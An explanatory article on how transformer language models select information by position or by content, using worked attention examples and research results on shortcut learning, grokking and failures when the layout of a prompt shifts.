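# Position-keyed and content-keyed mechanisms in language models, and why training on a fixed format is brittle

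## What does it mean for a model to go by position or by content?

A language model computes how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. To do that well, it has to find the few earlier words that bear on the next one, and there are two broad ways to find them. A position-keyed mechanism selects information by its place in the input, such as the first line, the previous word, or the third field of a record. A content-keyed mechanism selects information by what the words are or mean, wherever they appear. Research papers mostly call the first kind "positional" and the second "symbolic", "semantic" or "lexical".

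Going by position and going by content often give the same answer. If every invoice in a pile has the date in the top right corner, a clerk can copy the date correctly by following either the rule "copy what is in the top right corner" or the rule "copy the date". We can't tell from that pile which rule the clerk has learned, but we can from an invoice with a new layout. Companies similarly put chat assistants through format-rigid training, in which the layout or wording around the content hardly varies. The model may learn a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data but is not the rule the task calls for. Which rule it learns affects whether an assistant can tell its operator's instructions from a stranger's text, whether it refuses a harmful request, and how much a benchmark score is worth.

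### Attention and positional encoding

Almost every large language model today is a transformer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of how one works. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block adds its output to the vector at every position. The feed-forward block processes each position separately. Information moves between positions only through attention, so attention is where the model selects information by position or by content.

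An attention block consists of several heads that run side by side. From each token's current vector a head computes three new ones, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying with learned matrices. To update the token at place i, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token up to and including place i, and divides by a constant. The result for place j is the score s(i, j). A function called the softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

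weight(i, j) = exp s(i, j) / Σₖ exp s(i, k)

The head outputs the average of the values under these weights. A restriction called the causal mask excludes tokens after position i.

The dot product in attention has no term for position. Without positional encoding, a first-layer head attending from the full stop computes the same output for "the dog bit the man." and "the man bit the dog.", because the same keys and values enter the sum. Positional encoding gives the transformer the missing information about word order.

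The simplest positional encoding, learned absolute encoding, is a table with one trainable vector per position. The model adds row 17 to the vector of the token at position 17. Rotary positional encoding, or RoPE, is now more common. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding* (Gopalakrishnan, Csordás et al., 2025) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-v3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 among the models that use it. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. The dot product of two arrows depends on the angle between them, and the rotations change that angle in proportion to the difference between the tokens' positions. Position therefore affects the attention score only through the distance between the two tokens, wherever they sit in the text.

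Different pairs turn at different speeds. In the standard setting, the fastest pair turns by one radian (about 57 degrees) per token and the slowest by roughly a ten-thousandth of that (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024, *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*). Over ten tokens, the fastest pair goes round more than one and a half times, while the slowest turns by a thousandth of a radian. Fast pairs can therefore single out one exact distance, and slow pairs can compare content because distance barely affects them. Barbero and colleagues found that Gemma 7B puts most of the weight on the slow pairs, though a few heads rely on the fast ones.

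A transformer without positional encoding still has some information about position, because the causal mask lets later tokens attend to more predecessors than earlier ones can. Researchers have proved that such a model could in principle recover absolute positions from the mask alone. Barbero and colleagues doubt that the proof has much bearing on practice, because it relies on a theorem that a large enough network can approximate almost any function.

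### Three tokens, two heads

Han, Chai and Wang (2026), in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, write the attention score as a sum of two terms:

s(i, j) = content(xᵢ, xⱼ) + position(i, j)

The first term (the content term) depends only on which tokens are at the two positions, and the second (the position term) depends only on the positions themselves. A head is position-keyed when the content term is the same for every candidate, and content-keyed when the position term is the same for every candidate.

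Suppose tokens A, B and C appear in that order, and two attention heads read them from a later fourth token, whose own score we ignore. Every score starts at 0. The first head adds 2 to the score of whichever token is in position 2, and the second adds 2 to the score of B, wherever it is. In the original order, both heads give A, B and C scores of 0, 2 and 0. Since exp 2 is about 7.39, the softmax gives B a weight of 7.39 / (1 + 7.39 + 1), or about 0.79, and gives A and C about 0.11 each. Now suppose B and C swap places.

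| Head | Order A B C | Order A C B |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 2 to place 2 | 0.79 on B | 0.79 on C |
| Adds 2 to token B | 0.79 on B | 0.79 on B |

The swap lets us tell the heads apart, which we couldn't do from the original order alone. It is the smallest case of a position shift, which moves content to another place in the input without changing it.

A head can also give both bonuses. In the original order, B then scores 4 and gets 0.96 of the attention, so the head looks more reliable than either of the pure ones. After the swap, C gets the bonus for being in place 2, B gets the bonus for being B, and each receives 0.47 of the attention. Mixed heads like this are one reason a model can fail partially rather than completely when a layout changes.

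The sum is a simplification for RoPE. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues rewrite the RoPE score so that each pair of numbers contributes

(length of query arrow) × (length of key arrow) × cos(distance × speed + difference in starting angles)

The starting angles come from the tokens' content and appear inside the cosine along with the distance. A token's content therefore shifts the distance at which it scores highest, and the formula can't be separated into a content part and a position part. To test whether this hurts performance, they trained models to find the character a given number of places to the left or right of a named character in a random string. This task requires matching on content and then moving an exact distance. The model with RoPE got 11% right, while an otherwise identical model whose encoding left out the content-dependent angles got 95%.

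Other designs do compute a sum. TUPE, described in *A Survey of Transformers* (2021), adds a content-to-content term, a position-to-position term and a bias for relative position. Some models rotate only part of each query and key. According to *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025), the score in these models is a sum over rotated features, which depend on position, and unrotated features, which do not. The two-term formula is best read as exact for a few architectures and as a guide to the rest.

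### Definitions that do not need the sum

*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) defines the two kinds of head by what happens to the scores when the earlier tokens change places. This definition works for any scoring formula. For a fixed query token, let s(x, j) be the score that a key vector x gets at position j, and let π be any permutation of the positions before the query.

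- The head acts *positionally* on an input if s(x_π(j), j) = s(x_j, j) for every j and every π. Whichever key lands at place j, the score at place j stays the same.
- The head acts *symbolically* on an input if s(x_j, π(j)) = s(x_j, j) for every j and every π. Wherever the key x_j goes, its score goes with it.

The first head in the example passes the first test because its scores are 0, 2, 0 in every order. The second head passes the second test because the score of 2 moves with B. The head with both bonuses fails both tests.

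Both definitions apply to a head *on a given input*, and the same head can behave differently on another text. If all the keys before the query are identical, even a RoPE head that normally compares content acts positionally, because the keys don't differ in content. A head without positional encoding acts symbolically on every input, so when its keys are all identical, it satisfies both definitions. It then gives every token the same score, so it spreads its attention evenly and selects none of them.

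Urrutia and colleagues prove that a head can be both positional and symbolic only if it gives every token the same weight, and call this result the positional-symbolic exclusion principle. Suppose a head is both, and x_j and x_k are any two earlier tokens, at places j and k. Replacing x_j with x_k at place j doesn't change the score for that place, because the head is positional. Moving x_k from place j to its own place k doesn't change the score for that token, because the head is symbolic. So x_j at place j and x_k at place k had equal scores to begin with. Since this holds for any two tokens, all the scores are equal and the softmax gives every token the same weight.

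Real heads are rarely pure, so the theorem comes in a form that tolerates deviations. Let D_pos be the average squared change in score when other keys land at a place, and D_sym the average squared change when a key moves to other places, with the averages taken over all reshufflings. Then

variance of the scores ≤ D_pos + D_sym

For the head that favours place 2, the scores 0, 2, 0 have a variance of 0.89. D_pos is zero and D_sym is 1.78, which is consistent with the theorem. The head that favours B has the same variance, with the two deviations swapped. For the mixed head, the scores 0, 4, 0 have a variance of 3.56 and the two deviations are 1.78 each. The variance equals their sum, so no one can tighten the bound by a constant factor. A head that focuses sharply has large differences between its scores, so it must depend on place, on content, or on both.

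The same paper turns the definitions into scores that researchers can measure on real models. But x in the definitions is a vector inside the network, and it is close to being a word only in the first layer. In later layers, the vector at a position contains whatever earlier layers have added to it, possibly including information about the token's position. A head that matches on that information would count as symbolic by the definition, even though the mechanism as a whole goes by position. Gemma-2-2B, one of the models in the study, has 26 layers of 8 heads each, and classifying one head does not establish how the whole model works.

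### Four things called "position"

Papers use "position" for at least four different things, and a model may rely on one of them and be indifferent to the others.

| Sense | A rule that relies on it | An edit that breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute index | Copy the token at place 12 | One extra word at the front |
| Distance | Copy the token three places back | One extra word in between |
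| Order | Take the last date in the text | Swapping two sentences |
| Slot in a template | Obey what stands in the system message | Moving the text to the user's message |

Han and colleagues distinguish index from distance by the tasks that require each. Attending to the first token of a text requires a fixed index, while attending to the previous token requires a fixed distance. When a model copies or reverses a sequence, the required distance grows with the sequence's length, so neither a fixed index nor a fixed distance is enough. Among position encodings, a learned absolute table encodes indices and has no rows for positions beyond the training length, whereas RoPE gives access only to distances.

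Order is weaker than either, since it concerns only which of two things comes first. Urrutia and colleagues isolate it fairly well with a task in which a symbol occurs at least twice in a list, with a different number attached each time. The right answer is the number attached to the last occurrence, which has no fixed index or distance. They prove that a simple one-head model that solves this task can act neither purely positionally nor purely symbolically. They also prove that a head with two RoPE angles, one zero (so that it ignores position) and one nonzero, is enough to solve it.

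The fourth sense comes from the way developers turn a model that continues text into an assistant. A conversation has messages from different speakers, but according to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a popular software library, every such model still only continues a sequence of tokens. A chat template turns the conversation into one such sequence, using fixed text and special tokens to mark who is speaking. The usual roles are the user, the assistant (the model itself) and sometimes the system, whose messages contain the operator's standing instructions. An earlier edition, Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models*, notes that system messages usually come at the beginning.

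Templates vary a good deal, and Hugging Face warns its users that even two models tuned from the same base model may expect different ones. In the prompts that Urrutia and colleagues print in their appendix, the sentence telling the model it is a helpful assistant has its own system message for Llama-3.2 and Qwen2. For Gemma-2, the same sentence is at the top of the user's message, and there is no system message. The sentence comes first in all three cases, but its slot is different for Gemma-2.

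A slot has no fixed index. The user's message may begin at position 20 or position 2,000, depending on the length of the system message. The template region, which consists of the tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the model's reply, always contains the same tokens at the same distance from the reply, however long the conversation is. These tokens are therefore equally easy to find by position and by content.

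Slots also make the two kinds of mechanism harder to tell apart, because the markers are themselves tokens. A head that finds the user's message by its opening marker is keyed to the content of the marker, but it does not depend on what the message says. As in the character-finding task above, the computation is a match on content followed by a step in the text. When a mechanism involves a template, it is therefore worth asking whether it is keyed to the marker, the marker's position, or the words inside the slot.

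### Position-keyed does not mean wrong

For many tasks, the position-keyed mechanism is the sound one, and a content-keyed mechanism would be the bug. In the sentence about the dog, for example, only word order shows who bit whom.

Counting is a cleaner case. In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, with twelve layers and one head per layer, on two tasks with the same structure. The number task requires counting. The last token is a number that gives how many places to go back. If the model finds another number there, it goes back again by that many places, and if it finds a letter, that letter is the answer. In the sequence k, m, r, 2, 1, the final 1 leads back one place to the 2, which leads back two places to the answer, m. The letter task requires matching. Each link is a pair of letters, and the model goes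 next to the pair whose first letter matches the current pair's second letter.

The trained models solved the two tasks differently. On the number task, positional heads did the jumps, starting from the far end of the chain. One layer copied m onto the place of the 2, and the next copied it from there onto the last place. Symbolic heads then carried the answer through the remaining layers. On the letter task, all the heads that mattered were symbolic. Urrutia and colleagues also prove that a purely symbolic head cannot perform the jump and a purely positional head cannot perform the match. A purely symbolic head cannot perform the jump because its output stays the same when the earlier tokens trade places, but swapping k and m in the sequence above changes the right answer from m to k.

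Large models trained on ordinary text contain position-keyed heads too. In Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues found a head in the first layer that always attends to the previous token and one in the last layer that always attends to the current token. They show how RoPE makes a previous-token head possible. In their construction, every key is the same vector, so content has no effect on attention. The query is that vector rotated in advance by one step in a pair of dimensions that RoPE rotates quickly. After RoPE rotates both, the query lines up exactly with the key one place back and with no other. They prove that such a head cannot exist without positional encoding. They suspect that these heads matter for generating text one token at a time, which seems likely, given how much spelling, grammar and punctuation depend on the previous token.

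Position-keyed and content-keyed mechanisms are each a problem only when they don't suit the task. For example, a filter that blocks every message containing the word "kill" is content-keyed, but it will block a programmer's question about how to kill a frozen process.

### Position and exact wording

The filter also shows that "content" covers both what the tokens are and what they mean. This distinction matters when interpreting experiments that reformat a prompt. Researchers use the term prompt-format sensitivity when a model's answers or scores change although the prompt's meaning has not, for example after "Question:" is changed to "Q:" or a colon to a dash. A large effect does not show that the model goes by position, because the edit also replaces one token with another, and a mechanism keyed to the colon itself would react just as strongly.

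If B is replaced with a synonym that the second head has no bonus for, and the order stays the same, all of that head's scores become 0. Its attention falls from 0.79 on B to a third on each token. The head that favours place 2 still puts 0.79 on place 2. The change of wording affects the content-keyed head but not the position-keyed one, which is the opposite of what the swap did. In practice, many edits change both wording and position, since a longer label also shifts everything after it. To attribute a failure to position, an experimenter has to move the same tokens without changing them.

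## Why does training on one fixed format leave the choice open?

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the training data. For one prediction, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. Suppose the right answer is always token B, and treat a head's attention on B as that probability. On data in the order A B C, the head that adds 2 to place 2 and the head that adds 2 to token B both put 0.79 on B, so both have a loss of −ln 0.79, or 0.24. More examples in the same order would leave the two losses equal.

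Counterexamples give the two mechanisms different losses. If B and C trade places in 5% of the examples, the positional head puts only 0.11 on B in those examples, where its loss is 2.24. Its average loss becomes 0.95 × 0.24 + 0.05 × 2.24, or about 0.34, while the content head's stays at 0.24. Some tasks, such as the number and letter tasks of Urrutia and colleagues, contain so many counterexamples that only one mechanism can succeed. Training on one fixed format provides no counterexamples, so both mechanisms fit the data equally well and something other than the loss has to determine which one the model learns.

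### Where training goes when the losses are equal

Consider a single head that can learn both bonuses, with a for the position bonus and b for the content bonus. On the fixed order its loss is

ln(1 + 2e^−(a+b))

which depends only on the sum of the two. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the loss. Starting from zero, it therefore raises a and b at the same rate and produces the mixed head, the one that gave B only 0.47 of its attention after the swap.

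Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, doesn't help here. It acts like a penalty on the sum of the squared parameters. A total bonus of 4 adds 16 to the penalty if it is all in one parameter but 8 if it is split equally between two, so weight decay also favours the mixed head.

In a real transformer, the two kinds of bonus are less evenly matched. A bonus comes from multiplying learned matrices with token and position vectors, and one kind can grow faster because its vectors are larger or the starting weights happen to suit it. So the architecture, the optimiser (the rule for updating parameters) and the random starting point can all affect the result.

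A small counting experiment shows that both solutions can be stable in a working transformer. Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, trained a one-layer model to report how often each letter in a 15-letter string occurs in that string. For the shorter string A B B C A B, the answer is 2 3 3 1 2 3. To get a positional solution, they set the attention weights that carry token information to zero and froze them. To get a semantic solution, they did the same to the weights that carry position. In the positional solution, the attention pattern hardly depends on the letters, and the feed-forward layer does the counting. In the semantic solution, each letter attends mostly to its own copies. Both reach nearly 100% accuracy on new strings. When Cui and colleagues unfroze the weights and trained each model further,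 the weights barely moved.

The initial weights alone can decide which solution a model learns. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 numbers. They kept the training data in the same order and varied only the initial weights. Every model sorted perfectly, but some needed the attention in the second layer, while others sorted just as well after the researchers removed it. Only the models that used both layers could sort longer lists. The experiment shows that models with perfect training scores can have learned different algorithms, though it did not compare position-keyed with content-keyed mechanisms, because the models had no positional encoding.

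It also counts against the common assumption that training finds the simplest rule and that the simplest rule generalises best. The more complicated solution was better in sorting, but the simpler one generalised better when Gatmiry and colleagues trained models to find the smallest number in a list.

The architecture also matters because it limits which rules a model can learn. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, trained a single head to copy the token one place back in strings of 8 to 16 tokens. The head was perfect at those lengths with either RoPE or a learned table of positions. At 48 tokens, it scored 83% with RoPE and about 7% with the table, compared with 5% for guessing. A distance learned with RoPE on short strings still applies to long ones, but training never updates the table's rows beyond place 16. Both heads use position,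 so the encoding here determined which kind of positional rule the model learned.

### When more data changes the winner

The main part of the study by Cui and colleagues asks how the amount of data affects the choice. They use a "teacher" that produces the right answers and a "student" that learns to imitate it. Each input is a sentence of two tokens, and each token is a vector of d random numbers. The teacher replaces each token with a weighted average of the two, using the weights

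(1 − ω) × content weights + ω × fixed weights

The content weights depend on each token's component along a hidden direction. The fixed weights depend only on position. In the main experiments, they are 0.6 on the token itself and 0.4 on the other token. ω sets the mixture of the two, so the task is purely semantic at ω = 0 and purely positional at ω = 1.

The student is a single attention layer with one trainable vector, used for both queries and keys. It also receives a fixed vector for each position. The student attends by content if its trainable vector lines up with the teacher's hidden direction, and at least partly by position if it lines up with the position vectors. In the analysis, the training loss has a minimum for each case, meaning a setting that no small change can improve.

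Which minimum is lower depends on α, the number of training sentences divided by d. Cui and colleagues calculate the losses in the limit where both numbers grow without bound and α stays fixed. Over a sizeable range of ω, they find that the positional minimum has the lower training loss until α reaches a critical value, above which the semantic minimum does. They call this a phase transition because the global minimum switches abruptly from one mechanism to the other. Simulations with d = 1,000 agree well with the calculation.

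A plausible reason is that the student is given the position vectors but has to estimate a hidden direction in d dimensions from examples. The critical ratio also rises with ω, since a more positional target makes the semantic part harder to detect. Below the critical ratio in the main setting (ω = 0.3), a plain linear layer that can only use positions makes smaller errors on new data than the attention layer. Attention does better only once there is enough data for the semantic solution.

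For three reasons, the result doesn't support the conclusion that a model trained on enough data will end up relying on content.

- The inputs are random vectors with no template, and α counts examples, not layouts. More examples in one layout would not have the same effect as more layouts.
- The teacher itself goes partly by position whenever ω is above zero. Position is then part of the right answer, whereas a shortcut matches the right answer only by accident of the training data.
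- The calculation locates the lowest point of the loss but does not show that training gets there. To reach the semantic minimum in the main simulations, Cui and colleagues started the student at the teacher's own weights.

They also tried random starting points, using the Adam optimiser. With d = 100 and α = 2, runs ended up in either the positional or the semantic minimum. For larger d, fewer runs reached the semantic minimum than the positional one, and a considerable number reached neither.

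### When the layout varies but the shortcut still works

*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) bears more directly on layout. In its task, a special trigger token appears twice, and the model must predict that the token after the first trigger will also follow the second. An induction head, a well-known content-keyed mechanism, finds the earlier trigger and copies the token after it. But in the training data, the number of filler tokens before the first trigger always equals the number between the triggers. With three filler tokens in each position, the second trigger is at place 9 and the answer is at place 5, so a model can learn to look from place 9 to place 5 instead.

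Kawata and colleagues work out what a single large step of gradient descent does to a one-layer model. The step adds both mechanisms to the attention weights, much as both bonuses grow together in the three-token head. Their relative strength depends on how much the filler length varies between examples. Each length needs its own positional link (9 to 5, 11 to 6, 13 to 7), so varying the length splits the positional signal among many links. The induction head uses the same link for every length, so its signal isn't split.

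They measure this with a ratio R. Let q(ℓ) be the share of training examples with filler length ℓ. Then

R = max of q(ℓ)/ℓ, divided by the sum of q(ℓ)/ℓ over all lengths

With a single length, R is 1. With lengths from 3 to 8, all equally common, it is about 0.27. Kawata and colleagues prove that the trained model copies correctly in every layout if R is below one threshold, and fails in some layouts if R is above a second threshold. Both thresholds shrink in proportion to the number of different trigger tokens, because each trigger needs its own content link and the content signal is split among them.

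The answer is halfway to the second trigger in every training example, however much the length varies, so a positional rule still gets 100% of the training data right. Varying the length changed which mechanism the model learned even though no training example contradicted the positional rule. Three-layer transformers trained with an ordinary optimiser showed the same trend, though the transition was less sharp.

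The theory relies on a separate code for each absolute position. It also gives the model the previous token's identity, which real transformers have to work out in an earlier layer. Kawata and colleagues leave open which positional shortcuts arise under relative encodings such as RoPE. A shortcut based on a constant distance might not split up in the same way.

### When a strong shortcut helps the model to drop it

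When some training examples contradict the shortcut, having fewer of them can work better, as Chou and Hoang (2026) found in *When Data Imbalance Helps*. In one of their tasks, the model sees five whole numbers from 0 to 19 and must say whether the sum is odd or even. The shortcut is to check whether the first number is odd or even. They varied the share of training examples in which the shortcut gives the right answer, then tested the models on 2,048 lists where the shortcut is always wrong. A run counted as generalising if the model got all 2,048 right at any check during training.

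| Share of examples where the first number gives the right answer | One layer, two heads | Two layers, two heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% of runs generalised | 0% |
| 70% | 33% | 67% |
| 90% | 3% | 77% |

Chou and Hoang attribute the two-layer results to what they call shortcut saturation. The model quickly learns the shortcut and becomes confident on the 90% of examples that fit it. Those examples then have almost no loss and barely change the parameters, so most of the remaining updates come from the other 10%.

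The three-token head shows the same effect. With 5% of the examples swapped and both bonuses at 0, the swapped examples supply 5% of the gradient on the content bonus. When both bonuses have reached 2, they supply 44%, and the content bonus is rising about six times as fast as the position bonus.

Measurements fit this account. In the two-layer, two-head models at 90%, attention on the first place peaked at 0.67 on average and fell to 0.31 by the time a run generalised. On a sister task, where the shortcut concerns the largest number instead of the first, the examples that contradict the shortcut ended up with about 17 times the pull of the others, more than the 9 times that a group nine times smaller needs to offset the larger group. Chou and Hoang acknowledge that these are correlations, and they did not change the pull directly to test whether generalisation followed.

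At 50%, the first number carries no information, so there is no shortcut to learn, and average attention on the first place never rose above 0.15. The two-layer models still failed to learn the sum rule perfectly. In an easier version of the sister task, with numbers from 0 to 10, two-layer models with two heads generalised in all ten runs at every share, including 50%. Imbalance seems to help when the right rule is hard to learn and the model has enough capacity to learn both rules. Most of the one-layer models at 90% kept using the shortcut for all 15,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

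None of this applies to a truly fixed format, where the shortcut always works, because no contradicting examples are left to take over after saturation. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) tests this case with image classifiers and an artificial cue. When the cue matched the label in 95% of training images, accuracy on clean images was 58.5%. When it matched in all of them, accuracy was 10.2%, about what guessing gives with ten classes. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that in a small two-layer network, a simpler, misleading feature eventually suppresses the right one if it correlates perfectly with the label. Removing the last few exceptions from a data set can therefore matter far more than removing all the earlier ones.

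### Early heuristics can persist under a better mechanism

A model can hold both a positional rule and a content rule. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, followed a model that ended up with both. They trained a 12-layer transformer on 17-line programs. Each line but the last sets a variable to a digit or to another variable, and the model must give the value of the variable named on the last line. It may have to follow a chain of up to four assignments, such as z = q, q = b, b = 8, while ignoring other chains.

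The model learned in three phases. For the first 800 steps it learned only that the answer is a digit, and got about 12% right. Accuracy then jumped to 56%, mainly because the model began answering with the digit on the first line, or the digit on the second line if it had one. The first line always contains a digit, since there is no earlier variable to refer to, and it always has the same four-token form. The digit is therefore always the third token of the program, where a position-keyed mechanism can easily find it. The rule works fairly often because long chains tend to begin near the top. Between steps 34,000 and 105,400, the model learned to follow the chains, and its accuracy rose above 99.9%.

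Wu and colleagues used activation patching to check whether the model had given up its early heuristic, as its accuracy alone would suggest. They ran the same program with a different digit at the start of the chain, then copied internal activations from that run into the original one. If the model's answer changes to the new digit, the copied activations carried the information that determined the answer.

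For programs whose answer is on line 1, they copied the activations at the program's last token, a colon, just after the first layer. This changed the answer more than 80% of the time, and continued to do so until the end of training. The model had moved the digit directly from line 1 to the last token, without following the chain of assignments. For most other programs, it moved the digit from one assignment to the next through the middle layers. The heuristic for line 2, unlike the one for line 1, was active only early in training.

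Wu and colleagues conclude that the systematic mechanism developed on top of the line-1 heuristic and overrides it only when necessary. Even the three-token head can behave similarly. With 5% of the examples swapped and no weight decay, long training raises the content bonus without limit, but the position bonus levels off at about 1.8 instead of returning to 0. Once the content bonus outweighs the position bonus on every example, too little loss remains to push the position bonus down much further.

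A model can therefore score high on held-out data and still rely on a positional shortcut. The 99.9% was measured on programs generated in the same way as the training programs, so we can't infer from it how the model would respond if, say, an extra line at the top moved the digit from its usual place.

### Does longer training remove a positional shortcut?

Training on one fixed format sometimes leaves open which rule a model learns. The best evidence comes from grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data, and which can involve a switch between two rules that both fit. One standard test is to turn a statement into a question, a task that *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) traces back to work by McCoy and colleagues in 2018. From "The dog is asleep", a model can learn a rule about word order, which moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, or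 a rule about grammatical structure, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules disagree on "The dog that has barked is asleep", where the first moves "has" and the second moves "is", so training data without such sentences fits both.

*Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023) reports that training for much longer on data of this kind raised average accuracy on sentences with new structures to 80%, compared with below 20% in earlier work. Several runs came close to perfect. In this case, longer training settled the choice between the two rules, even though both still fitted the training set perfectly.

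One explanation is weight decay, which keeps shrinking a model's parameters after the model fits its data, when the loss has little effect on them. According to *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), weight decay removes weight in the directions where small changes don't affect the training outputs. In modular addition (adding numbers and keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number), models trained with several learning rules that can keep weight in those directions fitted the training set but stayed near zero accuracy on new sums for 15,000 epochs.

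If this is right, longer training moves a model towards whichever solution needs the smallest weights, which may not be the content-keyed one. In the three-token head, it is the mixed solution. The outcome also depends on the amount of weight decay. In the image experiments with a 95% cue, the model still relied on the cue under weak decay and failed to learn at all under strong decay.

The benefit is also hard to predict from one model to the next. In the grammar experiments, generalisation improved and then declined as the models got deeper. *Sometimes I am a Tree* links inconsistent results between training runs to the make-up of the training data. A model that has learned the right rule can also lose it. When Chou and Hoang used stronger weight decay on the largest-number task, 21 of 30 two-layer, two-head runs at 90% reached a perfect score on the lists that contradict the shortcut.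 With further training, 15 of those 21 went back to relying almost entirely on the shortcut.

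## What breaks when the layout or length changes?

Several of the small models described so far scored close to 100% using a rule that works in only one layout. Yudin (2026), in *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic*, tested for such a rule in models trained on addition written as text.

### The same sum, eight characters further on

The task is addition modulo 97, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 96 and subtracting 97 if the result is 97 or more. For example, 60 + 50 gives 13. Yudin randomly split the 9,409 ordered pairs of numbers, half for training and half for testing. The model is a two-layer transformer that reads one character at a time, has a learned table of 100 position vectors, and chooses among the 97 possible answers. Random guessing would be right about 1% of the time.

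The baseline model saw every training sum at the start of the text, in one simple format. It got 96.8% of 400 held-out pairs right in that format, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds. Memorising can't explain this score, because only about half of the test pairs are mirror images of training pairs (35 + 12 where training had 12 + 35). A model that had memorised its training sums and learned that order doesn't matter would get about 50%.

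Yudin then inserted filler text before the sum to move its first digit to a chosen position. Accuracy was 99.0% at position 0 and 0.7% at position 8, and it stayed between 0.3% and 1.3% at every later position tested, up to 64. Accuracy was 1.2% when the sum appeared in a question or command with unfamiliar wording. The paper's overall score of 14.9% for shifted sums understates the drop, because it is an average over seven positions and nearly all of the correct answers come from position 0.

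As a remedy, Yudin varied the layout during training. Filler text put each sum at a random position, at first between 10 and 30, then up to 50, and finally up to 70. Each pair was presented in four versions at once, and a consistency loss penalised the model for scoring the 97 answers differently across versions. One model was trained only this way. For another, Yudin also varied the templates (filler, natural language, or both) and added special tokens to mark where the sum begins and ends. A final model was trained with all of these changes but used a different positional encoding, ALiBi, which has no table of positions and instead lowers an attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens.

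| Position of the first digit | Baseline | Varied positions only | Full recipe | Full recipe with ALiBi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 32.0% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 8.0% | 22.3% | 30.7% |
| 16 | 0.3% | 97.0% | 96.7% | 33.7% |
| 24 | 1.3% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 33.3% |
| 32 | 1.0% | 97.3% | 97.0% | 39.7% |
| 48 | 1.0% | 98.3% | 97.3% | 35.0% |
| 64 | 1.0% | 97.7% | 99.3% | 36.0% |

Varying the positions also raised accuracy on unfamiliar wording from 1.2% to 60.3%, even though this model had seen no natural-language templates in training. Much of the baseline's difficulty with unfamiliar wording therefore probably came from the sum's position, or from having any text before it. The full recipe reached 80.5%, and 94.5% when the test questions contained the boundary markers.

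### Does the collapse show that the model goes by position?

The baseline behaves as if it reads its digits from the first few positions, regardless of what is there. But its scores would look the same if it had learned to find the numbers by content and the shift had disrupted that computation.

The position table is one possible cause. A sum like 12+35 fills the first five places. If the model ignored the blank padding after the sum, as is usual, training never adjusted the vectors for place 8 and beyond, so they stayed close to their random starting values. Moving the sum there adds noise to every digit, which can spoil even a content-keyed computation. The model can't ignore position entirely, because it has to tell 12 from 21. Han and colleagues prove a related result for a single head that uses only position. If the vectors for the new places are random and the target is in one of those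 places, the head picks it no more often than chance.

The filler could also explain the baseline's collapse. It puts unfamiliar characters where there had always been digits, and a model that never had to ignore anything in training may be unable to do so. The collapse therefore shows that the baseline's computation depends on the layout, but not that the model reads digits from particular positions.

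The models trained on positions 10 to 70 provide better evidence. They score about 97% to 99% at the tested positions inside that range and about 5% at position 0. Untrained vectors are a poor explanation for this failure, because other text filled the first ten places in every training example, and training could adjust the vectors for those places. But that text never affected the answer, so the simplest explanation is that the models learned to disregard whatever stands in the first ten places. The absence of any text before the sum could also have confused them at position 0, but accuracy is still only 8% to 22% at position 8, where there is text before the sum.

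Training on varied positions therefore widened the range in which the model works, but its performance still depended on position. That may be enough in practice if the training range covers every layout the model will be given. Yudin deliberately left out the first ten positions as a stress test, but a developer could leave out a layout by accident and not notice it from the scores.

The ALiBi model is the only one of the four whose accuracy hardly depends on position, but it does badly at every position. It scores 21.4% on held-out pairs, and Yudin concludes that it failed to learn the task. Yudin suggests that a learned position table, which ALiBi lacks, helps the model group digits into numbers. Han and colleagues argue more generally that ALiBi's position score is linear in distance, so it peaks at one end of the range and a single head cannot pick out a token in the middle by position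 alone. However, their models with two layers of four heads used ALiBi to find the previous token perfectly at three times the training length. Yudin's one unsuccessful ALiBi set-up, trained for 5,000 steps, is weak evidence against relative encodings.

### Changing the position numbers and nothing else

A cleaner test changes only the position numbers and keeps the visible text the same. Software that runs text classifiers can do this by accident. To process several texts in one batch, it pads the shorter ones to a common length, and an attention mask hides the padding from the model. If the software pads on the left and counts positions from the left edge, a 5-token text has positions 59 to 63 in a batch padded to 64 tokens, but 5 to 9 in a batch padded to 10.

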